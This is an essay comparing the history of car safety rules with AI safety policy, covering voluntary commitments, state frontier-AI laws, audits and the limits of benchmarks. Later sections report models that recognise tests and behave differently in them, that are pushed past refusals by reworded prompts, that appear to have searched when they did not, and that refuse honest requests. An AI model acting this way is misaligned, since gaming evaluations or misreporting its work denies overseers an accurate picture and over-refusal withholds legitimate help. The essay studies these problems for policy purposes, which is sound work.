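Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company faces intense commercial pressure and makes things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do". Both Amodeis could be right if safeguards that protect customers bring in business and safeguards that protect other people cost money. Neither has published figures that would separate these two effects.

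### Why careful companies may still want a law

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain how competition could lead even well-meaning companies to spend too little on safety. They begin with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Harm to people outside the car is an externality, and a company whose customers bear only part of the harm will tend to underinvest in preventing it.

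Lawsuits can make up some of the difference, but an AI disaster could cost far more than a company can pay. It may also be impossible to hold any one company responsible for a diffuse harm, such as people losing trust in what they read online.

Competition makes this worse when being first is valuable. Suppose that testing a new model for dangerous abilities costs $10 million and delays its release by a month. A company that waits while its rivals release their models loses another $90 million in business. If every company waits, none of them loses that business. Suppose the company would pay $40 million for the protection, because its staff care about strangers and it fears a scandal.

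| | Cost to the company | What the protection is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| It tests alone | $100 million | $40 million |
| Every company tests | $10 million | $40 million |

Each company would skip the tests if left to itself, but would welcome a rule that made everyone run them. This may be why some AI companies have asked for regulation. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, and that he had always advocated thoughtful regulation.

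The argument depends on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies seek only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. The $40 million in the example allows for motives other than profit.

Drug companies also compete with one another, but this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe drugs. If so, competition doesn't have to make AI less safe, but the AI industry would need similar pressures.

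Companies could also agree among themselves to be careful. Askell and colleagues say this is more likely when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose little if a rival cheats. It also helps if cheating brings little advantage and everyone suffers when cooperation breaks down. But the Justice Department's 1969 case against the carmakers over exhaust controls shows why governments should watch such agreements. AI companies could agree on a low standard and present it as a safety measure.

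### California's lesson from seat belts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back a technology. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI (the most capable models). The report cites an NHTSA estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. Requiring them did not stop cars from carrying people, make American carmakers less competitive or make cars unaffordable.

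This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks every safety rule is bad for an industry. The report's account of public opposition is less convincing. It notes that the United States required belts in new cars in 1968, and that 65 percent of Americans still opposed mandatory belt laws in 1984. By then cars already had belts, so the poll was presumably about laws requiring people to wear them. In 1965, more than half of Americans wanted a law requiring belts in new cars.

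People objected more to rules about their own behaviour than to rules about how companies built cars. This suggests that requirements for AI companies to test models and report incidents will last longer than safeguards that users run into every day. Refusals that often block honest requests could provoke the same kind of anger as the ignition interlock did.

Seat belts are also a poor guide to how safeguards that protect other people will spread because, as the report acknowledges, they mainly protect the wearer. A person can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The catalytic converter is a closer precedent, and it supports the report's main conclusion, since exhaust rules had only a minor effect on total car sales.

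### What companies advertise

Companies promote safeguards that protect their customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised that, with web search, the model's answers were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than those of the earlier GPT-4o. It also tells business customers that it does not train on their data by default. No law required OpenAI to reduce factual errors, so this fits the prediction.

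AI developers have disclosed much less about their effects on everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 34 percent for openness about training data, 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks, and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on the world after release. All three scores are low, so customers were not getting much information either.

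Anthropic's marketing fits the prediction less well, because it covers catastrophic risks as well as reliability. Some buyers may see a company's precautions about weapons as a sign that it will also protect their data. Protecting outsiders would then help sell the product even to selfish customers. But Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models available, and nobody has shown how much business it would lose if it kept the same models and did less to protect outsiders.

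### When one product protects both

If a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and sells that same model to everyone, a bank that buys it for its accuracy gets the refusals too. Safeguards that protect people other than the buyer can spread this way, as pedestrian detection did when it came with automatic braking. This works less well if customers can switch to an equally good model that refuses less.

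Outside audits could combine the two kinds of protection more deliberately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including confidential information about how it builds and uses its models. An audit would cover four areas:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
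- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users or third parties
- theft of models or users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, would give auditors more access to confidential information, so auditors would rely less on the company's word. The top two are not yet feasible.

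They also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A hospital would then choose among companies that auditors had examined for misuse as well as reliability. This would work much like the mining company BHP's decision to require five-star vehicles. The AI audit requirement was still a proposal in January 2026, so it is weak evidence that combined incentives work.

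### Promises that came before laws

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and calls the commitments one of the lightest sets of rules it compared. Many companies also published safety frameworks, which explain how they will look for dangerous abilities and respond to any they find.

Like the carmakers' 2001 offer, these promises came while governments were considering laws. California legislators were debating SB 1047, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. But Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so fear of that bill cannot explain every promise.

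Developers have only partly kept their promises. California's legislature later found that the major developers normally published a framework, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Some companies have also made their promises depend on their rivals. Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Both changes are consistent with the collective-action argument, because the promises would put a company at a disadvantage mainly if other companies did not make them too.

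### A model that Anthropic held back

The clearest evidence against the prediction is that Anthropic delayed releasing its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. The Stanford Daily's report of the delay does not name the model, but it was presumably Mythos, which Anthropic released only in a restricted form in April 2026. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Criminals with access to it could have attacked people who had never used Anthropic's products.

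No law required the delay, and a company that cared only about immediate sales would have had reason to release the model to everyone. Carmakers rarely did anything comparable for pedestrians.

But Anthropic's customers also had something to lose, because they run the operating systems that attackers would have targeted. Askell and colleagues point out that a company will take a failure into account if it is widespread enough to hurt the company or its own customers, though it may still give it too little weight. A car that hits a pedestrian harms one stranger, but a dangerous AI model could harm its maker's customers along with everyone else. AI companies may therefore have more reason than carmakers did to protect outsiders from the largest risks.

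The episode also prompted the government to act. The White House considered requiring developers to prove their most powerful models were safe before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access. By then five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release. The government did use its legal powers to restrict foreign access. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

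### From promises to laws

California passed the first state law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and as taking a "very light-touch approach".

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose outside assessments |
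| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, final version March 2026 | January 2027 | Optional, but developers must disclose outside assessments |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Required every year from 2028 |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

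However, the company writes the framework itself, as if a carmaker had to publish its own bonnet test and then pass it. The company can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so quietly breaking a promise is riskier than before. But unlike the European pedestrian rules, it does not set a minimum level of safety.

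CSIS found the same pattern in the bills it studied. Modest proposals that matched what companies already did became law, while stricter ones failed. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that New York's governor also weakened the RAISE Act after pressure from the technology industry.

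Illinois went further than the industry's promises. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that it is the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether developers comply. Latham & Watkins (2026) say fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This counts against the prediction that legislators will only copy voluntary promises, although no company has yet had to undergo such an audit.

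The three states can influence what companies do elsewhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. AI companies may find it easier to follow one safety framework everywhere, much as carmakers did after New York passed its law on seat belt anchor points.

The speed of these laws also goes against the prediction. Europe took about 25 years to move from pedestrian research to a pedestrian protection law. Supporters of light rules say that moving early requires some restraint. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Starting with transparency is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards work, but it is unclear whether legislators will add firmer requirements once they know more.

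According to CSIS, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers more models than any current state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. Under the Act's original timetable, duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine their makers from August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Those rules largely protect job applicants and other people who do not buy the software.

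### Smaller harms that the new laws miss

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a foreign health insurer's data portal and did little damage, and the company waited months to tell anyone.

The people whose data the portal handled would be third parties who had no say in how the company designed or tested its agent, and their government could not respond until it found out.

California's law probably would not require developers to report a breach with minor effects. It gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

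Even if the law applied, the company would report to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the foreign government. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours helps only if the law covers the incident. The new state laws are meant to prevent disasters, so victims of smaller harms still depend mostly on older laws against hacking and on companies choosing to tell them.

### Attempts to undo the laws

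Opponents of state AI laws were trying to override them before California passed SB 53. In mid-2025 Congress discussed a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it, according to CSIS. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, SB 53 ended a years-long lobbying battle and immediately became a top target in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

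Colorado shows how easily a law can change. In 2024 it passed an act requiring developers and users of AI to take care that their systems did not discriminate. The act would mainly protect people such as job applicants. The AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

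The frontier laws have lasted better so far. No federal attempt to override the states had become a statute by late November 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more, despite the president's warning. New York is also preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

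Congress could still change this. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

The current version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, which are the main subjects of the new state laws. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one would. States could then still go further than the federal minimum, as Illinois did with its audits.

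## Where does the comparison between cars and AI fail?

In some ways, AI companies have more reason than carmakers had to protect third parties without a law requiring it, because they may be harmed too or can prevent the harm cheaply. In other ways they have less reason, and these differences are probably stronger. The hardest of them to fix is measurement, because nobody can yet test an AI model as reliably as a laboratory can crash-test a car.

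### When the company is among the victims

Anthropic held back its most capable model, which suggests that AI developers have some reason to prevent disasters large enough to hurt themselves and their customers. This makes them more likely than carmakers were to adopt protections voluntarily, but only against the largest harms.

Even then, the motive may be weak. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $1 billion to the world. If the developer and its customers would bear 1 percent of the loss, it is worth only $10 million to them, and a developer that counted nothing else would skip it. The precaution would pay for itself only if they bore at least 10 percent of the loss.

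Competition weakens the motive further. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying he stopped holding back on AI and humanoid robots because "it's happening whether I do it or not". Someone who believes that sees little reason for restraint, even if they fear the result.

### Fewer people to hold to account

An AI developer often runs its model on its own computers, where it can see requests and block some of them, so it has more control over how people use its product than a carmaker has over drivers. An injured pedestrian usually has a claim against the driver, and there are millions of drivers. A few AI developers and their large corporate customers are easier to sue, audit or embarrass, and a company that expects to take the blame has a reason to be careful.

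The concentration of AI development in a few companies helps less than it appears to, because carmaking was also concentrated, and the 1969 exhaust case suggests that a small number of companies can more easily agree to do little.

### Shared safeguards and quick repairs

Safeguards that protect both customers and outsiders are probably more common in AI than in cars. Resistance to hidden instructions is the clearest case, and companies already compete on it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on an outside company's test of such attacks. This overlap makes companies more likely to protect outsiders voluntarily, much as pedestrian detection came with automatic braking, but it doesn't help with safeguards that only outsiders want.

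Software is also much easier to repair after sale than a car. NHTSA's 2010 *Special Crash Investigations* attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to airbags that inflated in minor or moderate crashes, nearly 90 percent of them in vehicles built before 1998. Gentler airbags could go only into new cars, so safety groups had to change how families travelled in old ones. The share of parents who thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag fell from 78 percent in 1996 to 18 percent by 2002.

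A developer that runs its own model can change a safeguard for every user in a day. Developers are more likely to add protections voluntarily when repairs are inexpensive, but they can remove a safeguard just as quickly.

A developer cannot recall copies of an AI model once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published or stolen. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a skilled user may be able to train it to stop refusing requests. This makes developers less likely to add safeguards voluntarily, because customers who dislike a safeguard can switch to a copy without it. A carmaker that fitted a soft bonnet to protect pedestrians never had to compete with free copies of the same car with a stiff bonnet.

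### When a safeguard gets in the user's way

Refusals can inconvenience honest customers in a way that soft bonnets do not. Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in one index of ten tests. People who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a switch to the weaker model.

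Suppose a safeguard costs nothing to build and gives strangers $200 worth of protection, but the customer loses $50 worth of useful work. In the earlier model of a purchase, a customer will want it only if they value a stranger's safety at more than a quarter of their own. The threshold was about 9 percent for NHTSA's bonnet standard, which adds to the price of a car but doesn't make it less useful. Refusals therefore make voluntary protection less likely, and they may matter more than any of the helpful differences because they can put off honest customers every day. Filters that made fewer mistakes would lower the threshold.

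Some AI users also intend harm, whereas hardly any driver wants to hit a pedestrian. A fraudster wants the victim's money and will choose whichever model helps most, so α, the weight a buyer puts on strangers' welfare, is effectively negative for this customer. Publishing scores could even help fraudsters by showing them which models refuse least.

A developer loses little revenue by turning away people who want to misuse its AI. Recognising them is expensive, because they disguise their requests, and a filter strict enough to catch them will block more honest people too. This expense also makes developers less likely to add safeguards voluntarily.

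### Losses that no company could pay

Carmakers could easily have paid for a pedestrian's death, though courts seldom required them to, whereas an AI disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth. Friedman compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay for Katrina, but only about 3 percent of the pandemic. Since a company cannot lose more than it has, lawsuits give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The potential size of AI losses therefore makes voluntary protection less likely.

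Friedman proposes a law under which the other leading developers would pay whatever the responsible company could not, with riskier companies paying more. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, and watching them is practical when there are only a few. But even ten companies worth $500 billion each could together cover less than a third of a $16 trillion loss.

### Disasters too rare to count

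Pedestrian deaths are common enough for researchers to see which cars and roads are most dangerous and check whether a remedy works. AI catastrophes have no yearly death count against which anyone could check an estimate of their risk. For example, in 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

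Without a count of the harm from AI, buyers find it harder to learn what a safeguard is worth, and companies find it easier to put off paying for one. This makes voluntary protection less likely, but perhaps not by much. Neither American carmakers nor buyers pushed for softer bonnets, even though thousands of pedestrian deaths were recorded each year.

Common AI harms, such as fraud and false medical advice, can be counted. For other harms, Bommasani and colleagues recommend drawing on simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened. They also recommend a system for reporting incidents. In medicine, such reports can reveal rare problems. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how an American database of side effects helped to link heart inflammation with COVID-19 vaccines, which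 led to a warning and adjusted doses for the boys most at risk.

### Less time to learn

Airbags took more than 20 years to go from the first cars sold with them to every new car. Fixing their worst side effect took almost as long. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991, and the yearly number didn't fall to one until 2008.

AI companies now replace their models within months, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms could be irreversible. Voluntary promises have an advantage at first, because a company can make one faster than a legislature can pass a law. But AI customers may not have time to learn from other people's experience the way airbag buyers did. The faster pace probably means more early promises and fewer proven safeguards.

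### Why a crash test tells you more than a benchmark

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators are wrong to treat safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for comparing AI models, like crash tests. Physics explains what happens in a crash. If a car protects its occupants at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them in the same crash at any lower speed, because the car has less energy to absorb. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model's refusal of one dangerous request doesn't guarantee that it will refuse a similar one.

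One study tested 11 models that anyone can download on 160 dangerous requests. It used 20 versions of each request, which differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation but not in meaning. Another model judged the 35,200 replies. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the version, and one model's varied by 20. In some cases a trivial change turned a refusal into instructions for a crime.

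The models were fairly small, and some of the mistakes may have been the judge's. With a 5-point spread, a benchmark could also still separate very safe models from very unsafe ones. But a few failures can matter a great deal when an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

Crash tests are also less conclusive than this comparison implies. Airbags that save lives in high-speed crashes have killed people in minor ones. Most cars that did well in IIHS's older frontal test did not at first do well in its small overlap test. IIHS's *About our tests* also warns that a close call for a dummy could be an injury for a person of a different size or in a different position.

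People trust crash tests partly because researchers have compared the results with real deaths, as Kahane did for head-on collisions. Researchers need records to make that comparison, but they don't need a complete theory. Weidinger and colleagues think AI evaluation could mature in the same way, with developers comparing test results with what happens after release and then improving the tests. They point out that Europe took decades to include pedestrians and cyclists in its idea of a safe car.

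AI will be harder to evaluate than cars. People use one model for thousands of purposes, the same question can produce different answers, and some harms may develop only over months of conversation.

### Forecasting what a model will do

The best reply to Stanovsky and colleagues is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the new model's release the researchers ran the same count on real conversations.

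Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of banned content became much more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Checks of this sort gave crash tests their credibility, and this one did not require a theory of how the model works.

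However, the method's forecasts for the newest of the three models were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous one. One forecast put the rate of using the web browser as a calculator, while appearing to have searched for the answer, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Forecasts can also go out of date, because rates often drifted more while one model was in service than they changed between models.

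Rare failures are harder still. If a failure happens with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolating to much larger numbers of questions. This method works best if future questions resemble past ones, but attackers will try to ask questions that differ from them.

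Other researchers have found patterns that link one AI result to another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from a few known ones. Given five of GPT-4.1's scores, it predicted the others with a typical error of 3.3 points. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) comes closer to the missing theory. It rates what each task demands and what each model can do, then uses both ratings to predict results on new tasks. So Stanovsky and colleagues are too pessimistic if they mean that one result never informs another. But these methods mainly predict what a model is able to do, while safety often depends on how it actually behaves.

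### Tests that the model can recognise

AI models can often recognise when they are being tested, although nobody designed them to. A car cannot detect that it is in a crash test, and Volkswagen's diesels could detect an exhaust test only because engineers had written software to do so.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 89 percent of the time and the weakest 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones within a few months.

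A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

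Volkswagen's software always made its cars look cleaner in tests, but an AI model that guesses wrongly about a test may look more dangerous than it is. Either way, the result is a poor guide to real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test changed its results little, but telling it what the test was for changed them a great deal, and a false description had the opposite effect from a true one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know that it was in a test.

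More realistic tests reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' study, a model labelled at least 98.9 percent of ordinary test runs as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. However, the best simulations need private conversations that only the developer has. When the simulations used a public collection of older chats, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. Euro NCAP could test a car without the maker's data, but an outside AI evaluator may depend on data from the company it is judging.

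AI companies are less likely than carmakers were to protect outsiders voluntarily, because that protection is harder to measure. Euro NCAP could make pedestrian protection a condition of five stars because it had a test that carmakers could not easily dispute. An AI company that spends heavily on protecting outsiders has no equally convincing way to prove it, so customers have trouble rewarding it even if they want to.

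### What Nader's campaign can teach

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument of Ralph Nader's 1965 book to AI. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts things into categories, and Li and colleagues used a version of it. Before Nader, the car industry spoke of "three E's": engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering meant road design, so none of the three covered the design of cars. Nader asked what a car did to its occupants and to pedestrians in actual use.

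Kroll and colleagues conclude that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. A camera system that recognises people more accurately makes fewer mistakes, but it may also make oppressive surveillance more effective. Its safety can't be judged from a high score alone, because it depends on who uses the system, for what and under whose supervision. Likewise, fewer false answers don't prove that a model is safe for outsiders.

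Nader's book discussed pedestrians, and the 1966 Safety Act protected "the public", yet Americans got seat belts and airbags decades before any rule on pedestrian braking. His success therefore does not show that a wider definition of safety is enough to protect everyone it covers. Kroll and colleagues also give narrow tests less credit than the history of car safety supports. Crash ratings measure one vehicle under artificial conditions, yet drivers of better-rated cars are less likely to die.

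Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on hypothetical future disasters and want attention to go to the people AI already harms. If they are right, losses too large to pay for and the lack of death counts matter less, and cars are a better guide. But several of their own examples, such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, were rare disasters, and they stress that people knew of the dangers beforehand and failed to act. Warnings can therefore come from sources other than a long record of deaths, though even a clear warning may not make people act.

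### How much can one industry prove?

A historical comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It found that they used the comparison to supply concepts, warn of policies that might fail and widen the range of options, none of which requires a close match. The history of car safety can be useful for AI in the same way. It shows that buyers may neglect people outside the car even when protecting them costs a few dollars, and that a combined rating can partly correct this, but it cannot show how often either happens in other industries.

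Anyone who chooses cars as an example today already knows how their history turned out. Suppose 90 percent of industries would fit the claim about buyers and third parties if it were true, and 30 percent would fit by chance if it were false. A randomly picked industry would then be three times as likely to fit if the claim were true than if it were false, so one that fits is fair evidence for the claim. But someone who looks through ten unrelated industries for one that fits has a 97 percent chance of finding it even if the claim is false, so their example is almost no use as a test.

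The history of car safety offers several comparisons, such as airbags with bonnets and Europe with America, which makes it better evidence than a single anecdote. But these comparisons involve many of the same companies and regulators, so they are not independent tests. A fair test would be to choose another industry and write down the predictions before looking at what happened there.

Aviation would be a good test case because it can harm both passengers and people outside the plane. Preventing crashes protects both groups, while quieter engines mainly help people who live near airports. If the claim is right, we would expect airlines and manufacturers to have improved crash safety beyond what the law required, but to have reduced noise mostly when governments made them.

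The chemical industry's worst accidents are closer than car crashes to those AI might cause. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Kroll and colleagues say that chemicals, aviation, nuclear power and finance changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safety. If chemical companies protected their neighbours well before any law required or threatened to require it, that would count against the claim that companies protect outsiders only under legal pressure. It would also suggest that fear of a shared disaster can protect outsiders more than it did in the car industry.
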